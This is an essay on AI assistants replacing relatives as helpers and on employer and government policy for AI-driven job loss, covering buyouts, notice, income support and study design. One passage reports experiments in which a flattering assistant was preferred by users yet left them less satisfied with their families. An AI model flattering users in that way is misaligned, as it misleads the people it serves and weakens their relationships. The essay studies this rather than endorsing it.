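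This record is encouraging about outside help in general, but less so about assistants on a phone. Public home care took over heavy, tiring tasks and left families the light and sociable ones. An assistant takes over some of the lighter help by answering questions, explaining letters, suggesting recipes and listening to worries, while relatives still have to do the lifting. Carers for frail parents felt relief when heavy care ended, whereas English grandparents, who mostly had lighter duties, did worse when they had to stop. If that difference holds, today's assistants are taking away the help that people are most likely to miss giving. Household robots that could wash and lift would suit carers better, provided that relatives still visited.

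Nobody has tested this directly, and there are reasons to doubt it. Grandparents lost the company of small children, which is a much greater loss than a phone call about pastry. Outside care in these studies was limited to certain hours and set visits, so families still had to share the work. An assistant is always available, so it may leave relatives less to do.

### The case for asking a machine

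Being the person everyone asks can be a burden. A woman who works full time and looks after her father may spend her lunch break ordering his tablets, moving an appointment and telling him again what day it is. An assistant could do most of that, and she could spend her evening visits keeping him company instead of organising his care.

This relief may not reach the carers who most need it. Medill's *Research suggests less busy parents use AI more*, an interview with a researcher at Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that parents take up new tools when they have time for them and trust them, not when they need them most. An exhausted carer may likewise have no time to set up an assistant for her father and teach him to use it.

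People who receive help have their own reasons to prefer a machine. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about their relationships. One man said that asking other people made him feel "like I owe them a favor". Another had noticed that people get impatient when he repeats himself. Many older people who have to ask their children to read them a letter must have similar experiences. An assistant lets them manage alone and keep quiet about their eyesight, debts or memory until they are ready to talk.

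Many of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed also thought that AI had improved their relationships, by calming them down before an argument or showing them the other person's point of view. They valued it as a neutral adviser, unlike friends who automatically took their side. The experiments with flattering AI cast some doubt on this, because users can easily mistake an AI that agrees with them for an objective one. Wan and Hwang also recruited people who had chosen to use AI this way, and did not interview their friends and partners.

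In a 2024 survey by the Digital Wellness Lab, around half of parents said voice assistants had improved their family's interactions and communication. Parents used them mostly for timers, reminders and calendars, which replace nagging more than conversation.

The argument is strongest for people who have nobody to ask. According to Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to for millions of children*, 12% of children who use chatbots do so because they have no one else to speak to, rising to 23% among vulnerable children. When these children ask a chatbot about a bad day at school, it doesn't take over anyone's role. But the figures also imply that most children who use chatbots do have someone to talk to, and for them a chatbot may come between them and that person.

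### Designing an assistant around a family

An assistant could suggest asking a relative when one is the better source of help. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes an AI toy that ran out of battery and told a five-year-old to find its charger. The toy did not suggest asking a parent, so the boy began searching the house by himself. That suggestion would have taken one sentence, made him safer and brought an adult into the game.

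With adults, the suggestion to ask a relative has to be honest. If Paul asks for an apple cake recipe, the assistant can give him one, so sending him to his mother would be a pretence, and she might see through it. If he asks how to make the cake he had as a child, she knows the answer and the assistant doesn't. The same goes for which relative had the heart condition, why two uncles stopped speaking, or how his daughter sounded last week. The Uppsala children made this distinction on their own, taking most questions about their own lives to their parents. An assistant that admitted what it can't know would send people to relatives whose help they really need.

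Another approach is for the assistant to support the family member who gives the help. Paul's mother could use one to write down her recipes, with her own remarks, and send him the one he wants. His daughter could see the problem on his screen and a draft of the answer, so that helping him took two minutes instead of twenty. Paul would still get help from his family, and giving it would be less of a chore. The office experiment offers some support for this, because people were more willing to ask for help when colleagues could already see what they had tried with AI. A family could have a shared thread of the same kind.

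A shared thread would give people less of the privacy that makes assistants attractive, so they would need a private one too. Families can also share an assistant by sitting together while they use it. Axios' *How ChatGPT is joining family conversations* (2025) describes a father in Utah who uses AI in some way every day with his children, aged four and six. The children still spend that time with him, although he may no longer be the one with the answers.

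Families could also keep some tasks for people who want them. A household might agree that Grandad helps with maths on Thursdays. If a child asked the assistant for help on a Wednesday night, it could offer a hint and ask whether the rest can wait. The helper's wishes count as much as the child's. Grandad may not want to keep helping with maths, and the only way to find out is to ask him. Software that inferred willingness from the number of past calls would probably send the most questions to the relative who already helps the most.

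None of the studies tested these designs in families, so their benefits are a guess. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers should judge assistants partly by whether they give people chances to connect and work together. To do this for families, developers would have to collect evidence from people who don't use the product, such as Paul's mother.

### Developers' rules and the charge of paternalism

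Some developers have published rules on reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section says models should avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them, and its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

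Both sets of rules deal mainly with emotional dependence, and Paul doesn't depend on his assistant emotionally. He asks for recipes and help with phone settings, so an assistant that answered all his requests would seem to follow the rules perfectly. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that people were less lonely when they gave up assistants they had used mostly for practical things.

Anthropic's test could be applied to a habit as well as to a single request. Paul would certainly endorse getting tonight's recipe quickly, but he might not endorse speaking to his mother half as often, which he never chose. However, an assistant usually receives one question at a time, with no information about who used to answer it. Even if the test were applied perfectly, it would depend only on Paul's view, though his mother has the most to lose.

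The obvious objection to going further is that steering people towards their relatives is paternalistic. Paul is an adult and can decide whom to ring. Some people have excellent reasons to ask a machine instead. A teenager may be gay in a family that would throw him out, or a woman may be hiding money from a violent husband. Others have no one left to call. Suppose an assistant suggests to a million people that they ring their mother, and for one in a hundred she is dead, estranged or dangerous. The suggestion would then hurt or endanger 10,000 people for a small average gain in contact, and it would annoy some of the rest.

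It is also odd for a company to tell its customers to value their families. Although the relative gets a call, the company decides when people need one. A company that learned which users neglect their mothers would hold information that most families would rather keep private.

But an assistant can't avoid influencing people. Whether it flatters them, how long it keeps a conversation going and whether it admits what it doesn't know all affect whom they turn to next. Users' choices are also an unreliable guide to what they would want on reflection. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions, 55% picked the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. In the three-week trial, the flattering version left people less satisfied with their friends and family.

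The objection is much stronger against some designs than others. It would be absurd for an assistant to refuse Paul a recipe until he has rung his mother. Suggesting that he ask her when she knows something the assistant doesn't is ordinary good advice, which he can ignore. Repeating the suggestion after he has ignored it, or raising it when he is upset, would be nagging. Children are different because adults already make many such choices for them, but a child who is afraid of a parent needs another adult to turn to.

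A setting that relatives choose together would answer most of the objection, because they would be doing the steering themselves. Paul could tell the assistant to leave family recipes to his mother, and she could tell it to stop when she has had enough. But few people look through settings, and those who would think of using this one probably call their relatives already.

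## Choices for those who deploy AI

Paul and his mother can decide together how the family uses an assistant, but employees have much less say over how AI changes their jobs. According to Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, American employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. An employer's stated reason may not be the real one, but so many people are now losing their jobs that the terms on which they leave matter.

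### Buyouts, dismissals and new posts

Forced retirement is linked to more depression than chosen retirement, so an employer that needs fewer people should ask for volunteers first. In April 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to the American staff whose age and years of service added up to 70 or more, about 8,750 people, and more than 30% accepted. In July it cut about 4,800 other jobs. Barth (2026) reports in *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* that this cut was smaller than the previous year's partly because of the retirements.

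Generous exit offers are expensive. GeekWire reports that Microsoft set aside $900 million for its voluntary exit programme, and the company later said it had spent less than expected. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) reports around 3,000 retirements, so the average cost per retirement was below about $300,000.

In October, Microsoft made a second buyout offer to about 60,000 staff in four countries. It had no age or service rule and paid only standard severance (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft buyouts*). Microsoft expected fewer than 5% to accept (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*). British staff had until 9 December to decide. The lower expected uptake could reflect the poorer terms, the younger staff or both. Microsoft has reported results on staffing and finances, but not on how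 those who left have fared.

A buyout offer can also put pressure on people to leave. *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) describes a 2025 memo in which a Google executive urged strong performers to stay and offered "a supportive exit path" to those who were struggling or disagreed with the company's strategy. A struggling employee could reasonably conclude that dismissal would come next. Employers can reduce this pressure by telling staff in writing whether refusing will affect their jobs and how long that answer holds, though this commitment limits what the employer can do later. Microsoft's July cuts came only about a month after the decision period for its retirement offer ended.

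The name of the offer matters too. GeekWire reports that some Microsoft staff in their late forties disliked hearing that they qualified for "retirement". That label seems to have freed older unemployed Germans from the social expectation to work, but it is unlikely to do the same for someone aged 48.

Moving people to new roles should do less harm than either kind of exit, because they keep their income and much of their status. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, wrote in *The latest in our company transformation* that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in a year. The figure doesn't show whether they wanted to move or how long they stayed. Retraining is riskier, because employers have to guess which skills will keep their value. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became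 programmers.

### Notice and the work that remains

The evidence on notice is stronger, because it comes from layoffs rather than retirement. Under Swedish collective agreements, workers over 55 get longer notice than younger ones. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares workers on either side of that age. Some firms paid severance instead of giving the extra notice. To separate the effects of notice and severance, the study uses the larger severance that workers under 55 received when their firm laid them off alongside colleagues over 55.

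Each extra month of notice raised people's later wages by 1.7% and reduced the time they spent without work. Severance did not raise wages, and it lengthened the time without work. People with longer notice did not find new jobs faster, but they did more of their searching while still employed, when searching seems to work best.

Longer notice costs firms money. Workers' output fell by about a third once they knew they would lose their jobs, and firms kept some people on after their work was no longer worthwhile. The total gains from the Swedish extension were worth 1.2 months of a worker's earnings and the costs about 0.9, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Firms bear most of the costs and workers get most of the gains, so firms have little reason to give long notice unless the law requires it.

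American law requires most employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. The department can't seek damages for workers who get no notice, so those workers have to sue. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey proposal that would require 90 days when AI is the cause. If the Swedish result carried over, the extra month would be worth about $1,000 a year to someone who later earns $60,000. It may be worth less to a translator whose whole occupation is shrinking. The Swedish study measured work and pay but did not measure mood.

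Severance may suit someone who wants to stop working, since it pays them without requiring them to stay. Employers could let people choose between a notice period and the same amount of money. They could also offer a phased exit but should not impose one, because its benefit may come largely from having the choice.

Employers must also decide what the remaining staff will do. Autor and Thompson compare how computers changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States over about four decades. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left accounting clerks the harder problems. Their wages rose by 39%, while their number fell by 32%. Inventory systems took over tracking and pricing and left inventory clerks mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13%, and their number rose by 175%.

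Leaving people the difficult tasks makes the result depend more on them, but fewer people can do those tasks. A firm may therefore have to choose between a few jobs in which people are hard to replace and many in which they are easy to replace. The evidence that this affects wellbeing is weak, consisting mainly of Gans's model and one experiment with a very small effect. Firms should at least avoid giving people responsibility in name only. For example, a payroll clerk should decide what to do when someone's overtime doesn't match their contract, rather than only sign off calculations she never changes.

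### What developers build and announce

Developers could begin with tasks workers want to give up, such as heavy lifting or copying data between forms. People who retire from unpleasant jobs tend to benefit, and carers feel relief when intensive caregiving ends. But a warehouse worker who would gladly stop lifting may still want the job, so developers should ask workers about the job as well as the task.

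The market may push developers to automate meaningful jobs, because in Gans's model they can profit from doing so. A developer that refused would give up some profit, and a rival could build the machine anyway. Governments could in principle tax such machines, but nobody knows how much meaning workers would lose or how much they would pay to keep it.

Tools that assist people look safer than tools that replace them. Young Americans' employment has held up better where people use AI to support their work. Autor and Thompson cite research in which AI helped new customer service agents become skilled sooner.

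But the distinction is less clear than it sounds. AI that helps a nurse diagnose illness takes over some of a doctor's expert work. A coding tool that frees a senior programmer from routine tasks may also do most of the work a junior one was hired to learn. Assistance can also be temporary. In chess and Go, people working with machines beat machines alone only for a short period. Developers who sell assistive tools should therefore not promise that the jobs will last. Autor and Thompson suggest that apprenticeships, residencies and simulators can replace any practice work that novices lose, though somebody has to pay for them.

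Announcements are harder to judge. Keeping quiet would spare workers the loss of meaning that Gans describes but leave them without warning, and the Swedish evidence suggests that people who know early find better jobs. That evidence is stronger than the evidence that demonstrations cause harm, so developers should announce early and precisely.

Hills cites a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which the best models matched or beat experts on nearly half of tasks from 44 occupations. Developers would help workers more by also reporting which tasks a system can do, how often it fails and what it costs to run, and they would lose little except publicity. Without those details, a worried lawyer might read the benchmark as a forecast that half of lawyers will lose their jobs. An exaggerated demonstration could discourage her as much as a capable system would, without giving anyone a useful machine.

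### Income, jobs and pace

Governments should secure people's income first and do it quickly. Deaths after Danish factory closures rose most in the first year, and American states with more generous unemployment benefits saw less harm. The New Jersey proposal would add 26 weeks of benefits for people who lose jobs to AI. This would cost the state money and could lengthen some people's job searches, as severance pay did in Sweden.

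Income alone may not be enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that a basic income would work better in societies with a weak norm to work, because it can't restore lost standing. It also leaves people dependent on politicians who may cut it. Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital instead, giving everyone a share in productive assets from birth. Dividends wouldn't need a political decision every year, though share prices can fall and governments can tax or seize shares. Owning assets gives people more control over their income but doesn't give them a role.

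Governments could offer optional jobs alongside cash payments. In the Rohingya refugee camps, a job improved wellbeing more than the same amount of cash, and Austria's job guarantee improved participants' finances and social recognition. The pay has to be modest, or the scheme may draw people away from other work, as secure government posts did in the Gulf. Hills wants AI companies to fund national service, paid caregiving and civic roles. Paid caregiving would meet a real need, but intensive caregiving wears carers out, so care jobs should have limited hours, proper cover and time for a life outside work.

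The pace of displacement matters because people who lose their jobs need other jobs to move to. The Danish closures raised deaths more where local unemployment was high, which is a reason to avoid closing several offices in one town at once. Governments can most easily space out closures of their own offices. Reducing staff only by not replacing people who leave is easier on existing staff, but it shifts the loss to young people who are never hired.

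An employer with a fifth less work could also move everyone to a four-day week instead of dismissing one person in five. Lottery winners often choose shorter hours, and the refugees benefited from working only about eight hours a week. But losing a fifth of their pay would hurt low earners, and people who wanted to work five days would still lose a day against their will. Nobody has shown that sharing work protects wellbeing after an AI deployment.

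### Objections to protecting roles

Protecting a worker's role can harm the people who depend on the work. Suppose a machine misses 4 tumours in every 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 8. No benefit to her wellbeing could justify keeping her in charge of the scans, because four more of every 100 patients with tumours would go undiagnosed. Autor and Thompson say AI could let nurses bring good diagnosis to rural areas that can't attract specialists, though medical associations may resist.

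Money raises the same problem. If a hospital keeps 100 clerks it no longer needs at £30,000 each, it spends £3 million a year. Forced retirement goes with about 31 more cases of depression per 1,000 people, so the hospital would avoid about 3 cases:

£3 million ÷ 3.1 ≈ £1 million per case of depression avoided

Even this is optimistic, because some forced retirees were depressed before they left. The calculation leaves out other harms, and the wages also support the clerks and their families. But the hospital could pay each clerk a full year's salary to leave and spend the whole £3 million on patients from the second year.

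This objection defeats the idea of keeping people in tasks that a machine does better. It applies much less to notice, buyouts or income support, which don't require anyone to preserve a job, and it doesn't rule out changing the job. A radiologist also advises patients and consults other doctors, and she may have more time for both if a machine reads the scans. The change is worth making if patients benefit from that time.

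Token jobs may fail because people know that nobody needs the work. The evidence is mixed. Some Experience Corps volunteers felt underused, but the refugees gained from a job whose usefulness seemed to matter little to them. A former accountant may be harder to satisfy than someone who has long been without work. Public programmes can reduce the risk by starting with work that is not getting done and by letting participants propose projects, as Marienthal's programme did. If a service stops and nobody complains, the jobs behind it were probably token ones.

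Jacobs's survey suggests that many workers would be glad to stop if they had a secure income, and having to keep working seems to have raised mortality in Spain. A government that kept everyone in work would harm some of the people it meant to help. This is a good reason to make job guarantees voluntary and to let people in poor jobs retire early, though it doesn't help those who want to keep working.

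A more basic objection is that officials should not decide what gives a life meaning. This is a strong argument against making income depend on approved activities, since an official might count coaching a football team as a contribution and writing unpublished poetry as idleness. It is a weaker argument against funding a range of options that people can ignore. Chan and colleagues recommend such a range partly because people find structure and purpose in different things. Current policy isn't neutral either, because unemployment benefits already enforce the norm that people should work.

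### If retirement is a poor guide

People who lose work to AI may be very different from retirees. If so, some recommendations would still hold, because they rest on other evidence or because people would have reason to want them anyway.

| Recommendation | Main evidence | Main cost | If the analogy with retirement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Cederlöf and colleagues on Swedish layoffs | Lower output during notice | Holds |
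| Fast income support | Browning and Heinesen on closures; American benefits in Chan and colleagues | Public spending, perhaps slower job search | Holds |
| Early, precise claims about AI | Swedish notice, by extension; the model by Gans | Less publicity | Holds, because people need to plan |
| Volunteers before dismissals | Hansson and colleagues on forced retirement | Large payments, loss of skilled staff | Partly holds, because people still get what they prefer |
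| Optional public jobs | Kasy and Lehner; Hussam and colleagues | Wages and organisation | Mostly holds, because the trials involved people without work |
| Keeping tasks that depend on staff | Gans; Nikolova and colleagues | Worse service where the machine is better | Remains weak either way |

### How to measure a deployment

Official records don't yet give a reliable count of jobs lost to AI or show what happened to the people who lost them. California passed a law in September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June that would make employers report each year on AI's effects on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in July, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the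 Nation's First System* (2026). New York had already added a question about automation to its layoff notices, but in the first year no employer reported a layoff due to AI. Another National Law Review article suggests that some employers may not have known whether they had to answer, or whether AI had to be the only cause.

A better study would start with an employer that has many similar sites, such as a bank with branches, and is about to introduce AI. Researchers would interview staff twice before the announcement, because the announcement may affect them. They would then choose at random which sites get the system first and which get it a year later. Staff at some of the waiting sites could see a demonstration early, which would test Gans's claim about publicity.

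The interviews would cover depressive symptoms, life satisfaction, daily mood, purpose and memory, all of which Chan and colleagues list as established measures. Interviewers should also ask people whether anyone would miss their contribution. Researchers would have to keep interviewing people who leave, for at least five years, or the study would miss those who do worst. The study should also include partners, who may account for a large share of the deaths that follow job loss.

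A study like this could easily be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of d, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group. If a tenth of the staff leave and each gets worse by 0.3 standard deviations, the average change is only 0.03, and each group would need almost 18,000 people. The researchers should therefore identify beforehand the staff whose tasks the system is most likely to take over. If half of them leave, the average change is 0.15:

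16 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 710 people per group

Colleagues at one site tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than a stranger would. With 20 people per site and a typical allowance for this, the number needed in each group rises to about 980, or roughly 50 sites. People at the waiting sites will know the system is coming, so the study also needs similar employers with no plans to introduce it.

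Companies that have already made buyout offers could support a cheaper study. Microsoft offered retirement to employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Researchers could compare employees just above and just below that cutoff, as they compare people on either side of a pension age. Only about 30% accepted the offer, so if leaving changed wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, the groups would differ by only 0.09, and the study would need about 2,000 people on each side. That probably means pooling offers from several firms. The result would apply to people who took a generous offer, not to people who were dismissed.
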